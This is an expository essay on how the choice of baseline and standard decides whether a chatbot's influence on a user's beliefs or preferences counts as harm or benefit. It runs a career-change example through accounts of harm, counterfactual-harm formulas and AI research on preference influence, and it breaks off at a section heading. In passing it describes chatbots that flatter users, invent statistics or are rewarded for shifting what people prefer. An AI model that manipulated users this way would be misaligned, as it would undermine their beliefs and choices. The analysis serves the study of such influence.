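# How baselines and standards decide whether a change in beliefs or preferences counts as harm or benefit

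## What a verdict on a change of mind requires

Teachers, friends, advertisers, recommender systems and chatbots all change what people believe and want. Nearly everyone welcomes some of these changes, such as a pupil learning to read a graph or a smoker losing the taste for cigarettes, and deplores others. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed many ways of telling the good changes from the bad. Their proposals differ mainly in what they compare the changed person with and what they count as better or worse, so the same change can be a harm under one proposal and a benefit under another.

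A final-year university student talks with a chatbot most evenings about what she wants from work. After some weeks, she gives up her place at law school for a carpentry apprenticeship. Her parents think the chatbot harmed her, but her flatmate, who has watched her dread law school for a year, thinks it helped her. They have all read the transcripts and agree about what happened.

The parents and the flatmate cannot settle their dispute until they agree on four things: what changed in her (a belief, a preference or a mixture of the two), what they are comparing the change with, what standard they judge it by, and at what time they judge it. They can then reach a verdict by classifying the change as harmful, neutral, beneficial or undetermined.

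### Beliefs, preferences and mixtures

A belief represents the world as being some way. It can be true or false, and people hold it with more or less confidence. The student may have come to believe that junior lawyers in her city work seventy hours a week, or that local builders cannot find enough joiners. A preference ranks outcomes or options by how much a person wants or values them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, which sets them apart from claims of fact. "She would rather be a carpenter than a lawyer" states a preference, but "she likes carpentry" does not, because it makes no comparison.

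Changes in belief and changes in preference are hard to separate in practice, because many preferences rest on beliefs. The encyclopedia's example is a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well drop the preference if she stops believing it. Similarly, perhaps the student has always wanted free evenings above all, and the chatbot's figures on lawyers' hours convinced her that law would take them away. Then her deeper wants are the same and only a belief has changed, so she would go back to law if she learned that the figures were wrong. But perhaps no correction would bring her back, because she now cares more about making things than about salary or standing, and would say so even if she knew all the facts about both jobs. In that case, something more basic than a belief about lawyers' hours has changed.

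Some authors deny that this second kind of change ever happens, and attribute the apparent change to underlying preferences that stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, among other evidence against this view, that appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones, and that most people remember enjoying different things as children. This makes it hard to deny that preferences really change, though it may be unclear how much they have changed in a particular case. Asking whether the person learned something doesn't help much either. Suppose the chatbot's replies included the story of a young solicitor's breakdown, and the student simply lost her appetite for the profession. The story affected her more as a shock than as a reason, and she might not regain that appetite after finding out that the story was false.

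Outsiders have even more trouble separating beliefs from preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the usual techniques for learning what people want from their choices and ratings also pick up beliefs, passing moods and biases. They therefore write of a changing "cognitive state" and leave open how much of it is preference. Political views, meaning support for or opposition to a policy, party or candidate, raise the same difficulty because they usually mix beliefs with preferences. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, give the example of a survey item on which people rate a federal minimum wage of $20 an hour from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour). Someone who moves from 4 to 7 may have a new belief about how many jobs the rise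 would eliminate, or may have kept the old belief and come to care more about low-paid workers, and the ratings don't show which.

Changes in belief are worth separating from changes in preference because most beliefs can be checked against facts that stay the same when the belief changes. If the student comes to think that local joiners earn more than junior lawyers, someone can look up the wages, which her change of mind has not affected. Philosophers describe the difference between beliefs and desires as one of direction of fit: a belief ought to match the world, while a desire moves a person to make the world match it. Some beliefs are hard to check, such as a belief about how happy she will be at forty. A few become true because someone holds them, as when a student who decides that she would fail at law stops working at it.

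With preferences, part of what one would check against has moved too. A common measure of how well someone's life is going is how far she gets what she wants. Write *u*₁ for the student's ranking of careers in October and *u*₂ for her ranking after the conversations:

*u*₁(law) > *u*₁(carpentry), but *u*₂(carpentry) > *u*₂(law).

She becomes a carpenter, which is the worse of the two lives by *u*₁ and the better by *u*₂, and both rankings are hers. Measures such as income, health and mood avoid this conflict because their definitions don't change when her wants do. But anyone who judges her by income or mood, against her own view of what matters, can be accused of paternalism. People who want to avoid that charge judge her by her preferences instead, but those have changed, so the conflict between *u*₁ and *u*₂ returns.

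### Baseline and standard

A baseline is the state or course of events we compare the actual change with. A standard is the measure we use to judge whether the actual state is better or worse than the baseline, or whether the process of change was acceptable. The two are easy to confuse when we call someone "worse off", because the phrase doesn't specify what we are comparing their state with or in what respect it is worse.

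Changing either the baseline or the standard can reverse the verdict. Suppose the only standard is the student's satisfaction with her working life, on a scale from 0 to 10. She was at 5 when she was planning to go to law school, and she is at 7 a year into the apprenticeship. Compared with how she was before, she has gained two points. But suppose that without the chatbot she would have gone to a careers adviser, found work designing furniture, and reached 8. Compared with that outcome, the conversations left her one point worse off. With the furniture job still as the baseline but income as the standard, the conversations count as a benefit again if designers earn less than carpenters.

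Even the claim that the chatbot influenced her needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues write that anyone who says an AI system has influenced someone must answer the question "relative to what?" Influence is a difference that someone or something makes to a person's beliefs or preferences, relative to a stated baseline. If the student would have dropped law that winter anyway, the chatbot had no influence on her decision relative to what would have happened without it, however many evenings they spent discussing it. Philosophers disagree about which baseline to use in defining harm, and some define harm without any comparison.

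An outcome standard judges the belief or preference a person ends up with, or its effects, while a process standard judges how the change came about, whatever its result. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish outcome harms from process harms, and their examples show that one can occur without the other. An AI system may give someone sound reasons to eat better, and the person may then develop an eating disorder. The outcome is bad although nothing was wrong with the persuasion. The reverse could happen to the student if the chatbot flattered her and made up statistics about miserable lawyers, and she became a contented carpenter. An outcome standard alone would give no grounds for objecting, but someone with a process standard would still object to the made-up statistics, perhaps calling them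 manipulation, even if she did well as a carpenter.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process partly because people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than they agree about outcomes. They observe that tracking calories can help one person reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good evidence and shame the client in the same session. This removes much of the advantage of focusing on process, because people who agree that manipulation is wrong may still disagree about whether the coach manipulated the client.

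Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that even a precise description of someone's changing preferences can settle which standard to apply. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Beforehand, he rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to go and exercise. The two examples are mathematically identical, with Diana rating the nudge, before and after, just as Bob rates the conspiracy theories. Yet many readers will side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana. If they are right, the reason must be something that the ratings leave out, such as whether the theories are true or whether exercise is good for her, and a standard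 has to supply it.

The remaining choice is when to judge. In her first winter on a building site, with a sore back and an apprentice's pay, the student may wish she had gone to law school. At thirty-five, with her own workshop, she may be glad she didn't, and at fifty, with bad knees, she may regret her choice again. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes the general point that people may come to regret what satisfied them at the time and approve of what felt burdensome. So a verdict requires a date for the outcome and, if her preferences are the standard, a date for those too. A later date makes the chatbot's influence harder to isolate, because many other things will have affected her by then.

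Assessing a change only later can also miss influence that fades. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot temporarily shifted people's stated priorities, and notes that the values active during a judgment are especially likely to shape it. Such a shift can decide the student's career if they write to the law school before it fades.

### Leaving minds as they are

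Designing chatbots to leave people's beliefs and preferences unchanged still means choosing a baseline and a standard. The baseline is the person's mind at the start of the conversation, and the standard counts every departure from it as bad. With this design, nobody has to say which career or opinion is better, and people get some protection against companies with something to sell.

People depart from their earlier preferences anyway. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that values differ between generations, that priorities shift as people age, that hunger affects patience, and that people often come to value an option more once they have chosen it. The wording of a question can also change the answer. People favour a treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures carry the same information. To keep the student's preferences as they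 were in October, a chatbot would have to counteract the influence of her tutors and friends, as well as the changes that come with growing up.

That would be influence too, and an undesirable kind. Carroll and colleagues call the result "reward lock-in". In their example, developers train a therapy chatbot on what a user called Charlie approves of at the outset. If Charlie endorses unhealthy habits of thought at that point, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them on his own. Kroner Dale and colleagues raise the same worry about opinions. If a developer rewards models for keeping users' views unchanged, the models may stop people from changing their minds when they want to.

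A milder proposal is that people may change, but the system should add no influence of its own. This accepts whatever other influences act on the student, such as law firms' recruiting brochures, and rules out help that she may want. People go to teachers and therapists because they hope to change, and El-Sayed and colleagues note a wide demand for persuasion in coaching and weight management. Kanwal and Tran conclude that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. That seems right about influence in general, but it doesn't excuse any particular instance. Although any chatbot will affect someone, a company can still avoid building one that flatters students out of law school.

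### Why the question has become practical

Developers now have to deal with this because experiments have found that conversations with chatbots measurably change people. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) found in *DeliberationBench* that these conversations shift political views, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that lasted at least two weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites the work closest to the student's case, in which people talked to a chatbot for twenty minutes and then reported following its advice on health, relationships and careers.

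These findings alone don't show whether the people were better or worse off for the change. Developers still act on an answer, because a training method can imply one. Many chatbots are trained on human feedback, which means that people compare or rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Carroll and colleagues argue that this resembles judging the whole interaction by the person's preferences at the end of it. On that reading, a conversation that turns the student towards carpentry counts as a success if she rates it highly afterwards, whatever she would have said about it in October.

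## Harm and benefit as comparisons

Philosophers who write about harm mostly discuss cases such as broken noses, stolen medicine and undelivered presents, but their definitions also apply to changes of mind. Suppose for now that the student's wants stay the same and only one of her beliefs changes. She knows that the law school would let her defer her place for a year, so she could try carpentry without giving up law. On Monday the chatbot tells her, wrongly, that the school doesn't allow deferrals, and she believes it. If it hadn't, her flatmate, who has misread the school's website, would have told her the same thing on Tuesday, and she would have believed that too. She is better off knowing the truth, but without the chatbot she would have known it for only one more day. Whether the chatbot harmed her depends on how we define harm.

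### Four accounts of harm

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, sets out three existing accounts and proposes a fourth:

- Temporal: a person suffers harm if and only if she is worse off than she was before.
- Counterfactual comparative: a person suffers harm if and only if an event occurs without which she would have been better off.
- Non-comparative: a person suffers harm if and only if she is badly off.
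- Hybrid: a person suffers harm if and only if she suffers ill-being or has less well-being than before.

The hybrid account assumes a neutral level of welfare, at which a person's life is going neither well nor badly. Welfare above that level is well-being, and welfare below it is ill-being.

The accounts give different verdicts on the student's case and on two variations of it.

| What happens to the student | Temporal | Counterfactual | Non-comparative | Hybrid |
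|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot talks her out of a true belief that she would have lost on Tuesday | Harm | No harm after Tuesday | Harm only if the mistake leaves her badly off | Harm |
| She has never heard of deferral, and the chatbot persuades her not to open the letter that explains it | No harm | Harm | Harm only if ignorance leaves her badly off | Harm only if ignorance leaves her badly off |
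| She knows the rules in detail, and the chatbot leaves her slightly wrong about the deadline | Harm | Harm | No harm | Harm |

The counterfactual verdict on the original case is hard to accept. She has lost a true and useful belief, and it seems odd to call the loss harmless because of a remark her flatmate never made.

The temporal account does worse with the unopened letter. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, gives a medical parallel: someone stops a surgeon from curing your blindness. You are no worse off than before, but that person has harmed you. Unruh considers a similar case, in which a doctor's drug delays a patient's recovery, and answers that the patient is still worse off than before the illness and that the delay prolongs this harm. This answer requires an earlier, better state, which the student lacks because she never knew about deferral. Unruh grants that the temporal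 account also fails for someone born with a painful condition, and adds ill-being to cover such people. This doesn't help the student much, because her life is probably above the neutral level even though she doesn't know about deferral. So on the hybrid account, a chatbot can keep someone ignorant of a useful fact without her suffering any harm.

The non-comparative account fails to count a loss as a harm when it leaves the person well off. Unruh's example is a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points. Seana Shiffrin, who defends a non-comparative account, accepts that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars suffers no harm. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, finds this strange and thinks the billionaire suffers a small harm.

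Rabenberg also describes a case in which the non-comparative account implies harm where there seems to be none. You have lost an arm, and a magician gives you a new one that often goes numb and hurts when you raise it. Having such an arm is a bad state, and the magician put you in it, but the magician hasn't harmed you. Similarly, suppose a chatbot argues a man out of believing that vaccines contain microchips and leaves him believing only that they don't work. He is still wrong, and the chatbot gave him his new mistake, but he is closer to the truth than he was. Elizabeth Harman, another defender of non-comparative harm, replies that the helper in such cases hasn't caused a bad state and has only prevented a worse one. Rabenberg answers that having the mediocre arm is a new state, which the magician did cause.

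Unruh defends the temporal part of the hybrid account by distinguishing suffering harm from harming. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that slows her decline. The patient is worse off than before, so she suffers harm, but it would be absurd to say the doctor harmed her. Unruh suggests that the counterfactual account appeals to people because it captures when one person harms another, but that it is less good at capturing who is in a harmed state. On this view, the student suffered a harm on Monday, whatever her flatmate was going to say, and whether the chatbot harmed her is a separate question. Developers mostly need to answer that second question, because what the chatbot does is the part they can change, so they have to deal with the counterfactual account and its two best-known problems.

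### Failing to help

In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states the counterfactual account for events. On this account, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. The closest such world is the one most like ours.

Ben Bradley, in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), objects to the counterfactual account with a story about Batman, who buys golf clubs for Robin. Robin would have enjoyed them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them for himself. Robin is worse off than if Batman hadn't changed his mind, so on this account Batman has harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman has merely failed to benefit him. This is called the omission problem, and it matters for chatbots because a chatbot could always have told someone more useful truths than it did.

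Justin Klocksiem replied to such cases in 2012 with a story about Archie, who buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. As Hanna explains the reply, Archie changes his mind so easily that he was probably never going to hand over the hat. So even in the closest world where he doesn't change his mind, Jughead may still go without it. Klocksiem's general idea is that we speak of harm when an intervention prevented someone from becoming better off as they were on course to, and of a failure to benefit when it would have taken an intervention to make them better off.

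Hanna accepts this for selfish whims but not for every change of mind. If a fashion critic mocked the hat and made Archie doubt that Jughead would like it, the closest world may be one where Archie ignores the critic and gives Jughead the hat. In that case Archie's change of mind does harm Jughead, and Hanna thinks Batman's change of mind harms Robin in the same way. The Joker harms Robin by preventing a benefit, and he does so only by getting Batman to change his mind, so Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too, though only a little. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong.

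This doesn't turn every omission into a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one where the idea never crossed his mind, in which case Robin still wouldn't have the car. So on Hanna's account, it matters what the chatbot was on course to do. Suppose its developers had written a reminder about deferral and then deleted it to shorten the replies. The deletion harmed the student if she would otherwise have read the reminder. If nobody had ever thought of a reminder, there was no deletion that could have harmed her.

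Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, offers a simpler test on which you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the clubs, because Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing. Giving the clubs to the Joker wouldn't harm Robin either, and because that is certainly an action, this case defeats the reply that Batman merely failed to act.

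On this view, if Bob adopts a dog and then ignores it, his neglect surprisingly seems to count as a failure to benefit the dog rather than a harm. Immerman accepts this and adds that some failures to benefit are far worse than some harms, especially when someone has taken on a duty to help. Similarly, if an online tutor leaves a pupil's mistakes uncorrected, its developers could say that it did no harm, but the pupil's parents would still have good reason to complain.

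### Harm that would have happened anyway

In another of Bradley's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack made almost no difference to how long he lived, so on the counterfactual account it didn't harm him. Philosophers call this the preemption problem, because one cause acts before another can. The student's case has the same structure, with the chatbot in place of the heart attack and the flatmate in place of the cannonball.

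Hanna, building on Klocksiem, replies that the heart attack is a *pro tanto* harm, meaning that it is harmful in some respect, but not harmful overall. Similarly, life-saving surgery is harmful in one respect, because it is invasive, but beneficial overall. Batman's heart attack is harmful in some respect because it hurts and because it is one of a group of events that together deprive him of his future. It is harmful overall only if it hurts more than the cannonball would have. Bradley grants that this is somewhat plausible, since a Batman who knew that one or the other was coming would hardly care which.

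The same reply applies to the student. The chatbot's mistake and her flatmate's together ensured that she would lose her belief, so the chatbot's mistake was harmful in that respect but made little difference overall. The reply is awkward for misinformation in general, though, because it implies that if a man would have picked up the same falsehood from any of a dozen sources, whichever reaches him first does him no overall harm.

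Alastair Norcross gives a harder case. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach known for his temper, chokes a philosopher who has annoyed him. Without his anger-management classes, Knight would have dismembered the philosopher. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the choking was good for the philosopher overall. A company could similarly defend a misleading chatbot by pointing to an even more misleading one that it nearly released.

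For free acts like Knight's, Hanna's revised account compares what happened with the closest world in which the agent doesn't freely perform an act of that type. The agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. Knight chokes the philosopher because he intends to hurt him, so the comparison is with what would have happened if Knight hadn't tried to hurt him at all. Immerman responds by supposing that Knight also has the delusion that a beating with a baseball bat improves people's characters. If Knight hadn't wanted to hurt the philosopher, he would have tried to help him by beating him with the bat and injured him even more. Hanna's revised account then implies that the choking did no overall harm.

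Immerman compares the choking with Knight doing nothing, which gives the right answer with or without the bat. This comparison also defeats the company's excuse, provided that doing nothing means releasing no chatbot. But it doesn't show that the chatbot harmed the student, because her flatmate would have misinformed her the next day if the chatbot had done nothing. Immerman relies on this kind of comparison to clear a rescuer who dislocates a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of the path of a drunk driver, and it clears the chatbot in the same way.

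### Dropping harm, or tying it to context

Bradley concluded from these problems that moral theorists should stop appealing to harm and use better-behaved notions instead. He calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" in a passage quoted in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). *Harm as negative prudential value* rejects his proposal as premature and impracticable, arguing that it is hard to see how moral theory could proceed without the concept. People who study persuasion could follow Bradley's advice more easily than most, because they could report how many users lost a true belief and never mention harm. But they would still need a baseline, because they would have to say whether those users would have kept the belief without the chatbot.

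In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Norcross keeps the word "harm" but makes it relative. An act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate. In his example, his father's will leaves him half of an estate that he would have inherited in full without a will. The will harmed him if we are discussing his plans to invest the whole estate. But if we are discussing what a bad son he has been, the appropriate alternative may be that he gets nothing, and then the will benefited him. Similarly, the student's parents and flatmate could both be right if they are having different conversations.

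Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, finds Norcross's view hard to believe. On that view, someone could truthfully say, "I called the act a harm yesterday, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harm." Someone could also know everything about an act and its effects and still not know whether yesterday's speaker was right to call it a harm, because they know too little about yesterday's conversation. Competent speakers know that "I" and "here" refer to different things when different people use them. If "harm" shifted similarly, Eggleston argues, they would probably have noticed.

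The two also disagree about whether doing nothing is the right comparison. Norcross imagines a visitor who finds a scientist's machine. If she presses no button, a victim will suffer agony. Button 99 reduces the pain slightly, button 98 a little more, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it altogether. She presses 99. Norcross thinks she has plainly harmed the victim, though he would have suffered more if she had done nothing. Eggleston replies that she behaved monstrously but still benefited him very slightly. He supports this by reversing the case. If someone will feel extreme pleasure when no button is pressed, and button 99 takes a little of it away, then pressing 99 is a harm, even though every other button would take away more.

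Eggleston abandons the closest-world version of the counterfactual account because of the Bobby Knight case, and instead defends comparing an act with what would happen if the agent were inactive or absent. His view is close to Immerman's, and to that of the AI researchers who compare a system's influence on a person's preferences with how those preferences would evolve naturally. Some readers will still side with Norcross about button 99. A chatbot that could correct a hundred of a user's mistakes but deliberately corrects only one does better than if it had said nothing, but that seems too low a standard for a chatbot.

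Northcott instead holds that a question about harm always compares alternatives. We ask whether one event rather than another left the person worse off, and once we have named both, the answer is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened. Immerman objects that almost any act then counts as a harm relative to something. For example, giving a needy person a hundred dollars is a harm compared with giving two hundred. This objection is serious if we want a rule such as "do no harm" to tell us what to do, because the rule would forbid nearly everything. It matters less when we assess a chatbot. If a developer reports that users ended up worse informed than they would have been with a search engine, readers know what the claim means and can ask for a different comparison.

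### Measuring harm against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual account into a formula. In place of "if the event had not occurred" they put a default action, which the person asking the question has to choose. Write *a* for the action taken, *a*₀ for the default action, *x* for the circumstances, *y* for the actual outcome and *U* for the user's utility, a number that represents how much she values an outcome. The harm is then

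*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*a*₀, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}.

The sum runs over every outcome *y*′ that the default action might have produced. P(*y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) is the probability that it would have produced *y*′ for this person, given what actually happened to her. Because of the max, only default outcomes better than the actual one add to the harm. The benefit *b* has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Averaging harm and benefit over an action's possible outcomes gives its expected harm and expected benefit before anyone takes it.

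Richens and colleagues prove that these two quantities account for the whole difference in expected utility:

E[*U* | *a*, *x*] − E[*U* | *a*₀, *x*] = E[*b* | *a*, *x*] − E[*h* | *a*, *x*].

For any actual outcome and any default outcome, at least one of the two max terms is zero, so benefit minus harm equals the difference in utility between the outcomes. Averaging over all pairs proves the theorem. An action can therefore do more harm than another and have the same expected utility, as long as its benefit is greater by the same amount.

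In the main example, half the patients with a disease survive without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, but only the second kills some who would have recovered untreated.

The example carries over to beliefs. Suppose that 50% of users hold the true view on some question without help. Chatbot A corrects 60% of those in error and misleads nobody. Chatbot B leaves 80% of each group right, whether or not they would have been right without it. For every hundred users, this gives:

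| | No chatbot | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and would have been right without help | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Right, but would have been wrong without help | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Total right | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong, but would have been right without help | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one 0, and the default is no chatbot, then A has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0. B has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Both improve on the default by 0.3, as the theorem requires, but B misleads 10% of all users, who would have held true beliefs without it.

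An ordinary experiment would miss this. If researchers randomly gave people A, B or no chatbot and then asked them the question, 80%, 80% and 50% would answer correctly. For either chatbot, those figures are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 20% of users being misled. Richens and colleagues stress that outcome statistics alone cannot reveal harm, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment. Unlike doctors, researchers who study beliefs can ask people what they think beforehand, then count how many went from right to wrong. But this measures harm only if people's views would otherwise have stayed the same, and the student's would have changed anyway.

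The choice of default can also reverse the comparison. Suppose B is already in use and becomes the default, and the two chatbots' failures are independent. A leaves 20% of users in error, and B would have corrected 80% of them, so A now harms 16% of all users. A still misleads nobody, and it harms those users only in the sense that they miss a correction B would have given them.

Someone who minds harm more than lost benefit can include this preference in the objective by subtracting λ*h* from the utility, as Richens and colleagues do, where λ measures the aversion to harm. With no chatbot as the default and λ = 1, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7. When Richens and colleagues applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, they found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment's effect.

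### Measuring harm against a default utility

Beckers and colleagues also use a default, but theirs is a level of utility rather than an action. On their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The utility of the actual outcome is below the default utility *d*.
- There is an alternative action such that taking the actual one instead caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

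Their definition of causation, taken from Halpern's earlier work, lets us hold some actual facts fixed while we imagine the alternative. In Bradley's story, the cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive. The same reasoning resolves the student's case. Her flatmate never misinformed her. If we hold that fixed and remove the chatbot's false statement, she keeps her true belief. The chatbot therefore harmed her if the default is knowing about deferral.

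Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and they regard disagreement about it as a feature of their definition. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in a European country where they can't. Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, unless Robin is his caddy and has received a set every season. Similarly, people who disagree about whether a chatbot harmed someone by not mentioning deferral may be disagreeing about what its users are entitled to expect.

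Each team has criticised the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues point out that under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action can never be harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, as seems obvious, then the doctor has done no harm, even though the drug clearly left the patient worse off. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply moral approval. They say that to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, we should compare it with no treatment.

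They also disagree about preemption. Richens and colleagues handle it by leaving out some of an action's effects, such as those that run through another person's response. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, they ignore the fact that Alice's theft stopped Eve's. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom to get the answer they want. Richens and colleagues defend that freedom with two examples. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture at Eve's hands. People tend to think that Alice harmed Bob only in the theft, but the two cases have the same causal structure, so no formula that uses only causal structure and utilities can give both verdicts.

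In return, Richens and colleagues argue that a default utility makes some harmless acts count as harmful. Suppose Alice, who owes Bob nothing, keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to him. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had a club. The default has to be higher than Bob's welfare after the robbery, or the robbery would count as harmless. But with that default, Alice has harmed Bob too. A default utility can also make a harmful act count as harmless. If Alice steals money from Bob and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity, he ends up at his default level, so the theft did him no harm on the definition of Beckers and colleagues. The same would be true if the chatbot misinformed the student and a tutor corrected her an hour later.

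The freedom that Beckers and colleagues complain about is a real risk, because a company that chooses both the default action and which effects count can find almost any chatbot harmless. But a company that chooses the default utility can do much the same by setting it low. A default action is more practical for comparing chatbots across many users, because researchers can give it to a control group. A default utility suits an individual complaint better, since people who complain usually have in mind something they were entitled to expect.

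### When the measure of welfare changes

All these definitions assume some way of telling how well off a person is. Unruh wants an account of harm to be neutral between theories of welfare, so that people who disagree about what makes a life go well can still use it. *Harm as negative prudential value* objects that this neutrality is of limited use, because nobody can judge whether a person is worse off without some view of what makes a person well off.

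In the example of the student's belief about deferral, her preferences stayed the same. If the chatbot changes them and we judge harm by her preferences, we have to choose between her October ratings and her later ones. Suppose that she rates law at 8 and carpentry at 5 in October, then law at 4 and carpentry at 7 after the conversations, and that she becomes a carpenter when by default she would have gone to law school. The chatbot harmed her by 3 points on her October ratings but benefited her by 3 on her later ones. If we rate each life by the preferences she would have while living it, law gets 8 and carpentry 7, which is a harm of 1, but only if a point means the same on both scales. Richens and colleagues use a single *U* for both the actual and the default outcome, so their formula doesn't specify which ratings to use, and measuring against a default utility leaves the same choice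 open.

Defining harm by the person's own point of view leaves open whether changing that point of view harms them. *Harm as negative prudential value* takes this approach and gives the example of a woman who enjoys a meal without knowing that it isn't vegan. On this account, the meal harms her because she disvalues eating animal products. If a chatbot had talked her out of that view a week earlier, the meal would have done her no harm, but we would still have to decide whether the conversation harmed her.

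## Compared with what

The student who gave up law for carpentry talked to her tutors, her flatmate and her parents as well as to the chatbot. Suppose her preference for carpentry over law, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 30 in October to 70 the following spring. That is 40 points above where she started. If it would have reached 60 without the chatbot, the chatbot raised it by only 10. If a careers adviser would have raised it to 80, the chatbot left it 10 points lower than the adviser would have.

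Researchers have used all three of these baselines. Those who study recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products people see, have added a fourth: the person as she would be if the system had shown her a neutral selection, such as random items.

### The person at the start

The initial state is the easiest baseline to measure. Researchers ask people what they think before and after, and count any difference as influence. But people's minds change anyway, and many of the changes are good, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A news recommender, for example, can keep someone informed. Suppose a commuter learns from her news feed that her train line has closed. Her new belief counts entirely as the feed's influence under this baseline, although she would have learned of the closure from a notice at the station an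 hour later.

Comparing people with their initial state also misses influence that stops them from changing. Suppose a man would have tired of a betting app and stopped betting, but its messages keep him as keen as he was in January. He gives the same answers about betting before and after the messages, so by this baseline they had no influence on him.

These errors are small in a twenty-minute experiment, because little else can change a person's mind in that time, but they grow with the length of the study.

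### If the system had done nothing

The usual remedy is to compare the person with how she would have changed if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues made this precise in 2024. In their model, a person has a cognitive state *θ* at each step, which determines how she would rate anything the system might do. A policy *π* is the system's rule for choosing its actions, and the inaction policy *π*₀ chooses to do nothing at every step. Over *H* steps, the person goes through a trajectory of states

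*ξ* = (*θ*₀, *θ*₁, …, *θ*_{*H*−1}).

Chance plays a part in how people change, so the same policy can lead to different trajectories. Natural evolution is the probability distribution over trajectories under the inaction policy, P(*ξ* | *π*₀). A policy influences the person if and only if it gives a different distribution:

P(*ξ* | *π*) ≠ P(*ξ* | *π*₀).

Suppose that without the chatbot, the student has a 50% chance of sticking with law, a 30% chance of switching to carpentry at Christmas and a 20% chance of switching at Easter. If the chatbot raises the chance of a Christmas switch to 50% and removes the chance of an Easter one, it has influenced her, even though she is no more likely to end up a carpenter. The definition covers how her preferences develop over time as well as where they end up. It also covers accidental influence, so a system that acted at random, with nothing to gain from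 changing anyone, would still influence people if their preferences developed differently than they would have without it.

Under this definition, influence is either present or absent, so a nudge that changes her chances by a hundredth of a percent counts as much as a conversion. The definition also shares a problem with the counterfactual account of harm. If a man uses two video apps and either alone would have won him over to an extreme diet, by this definition neither app influenced his eating.

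It can also be hard to say what "doing nothing" means. If someone tells a chatbot that she is thinking of leaving her husband and it returns a blank screen, she may take that as a rebuff. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution about influence in cases where defining it is especially hard.

Researchers have come closest to testing "no system" on real people by paying or persuading them to stop using one. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment before the 2018 US elections in which people chosen at random lost access to Facebook. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Compared with not using it, using Facebook therefore made people better informed, or at least more exposed to news, but also more polarised and less happy.

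### Random, popular and chronological feeds

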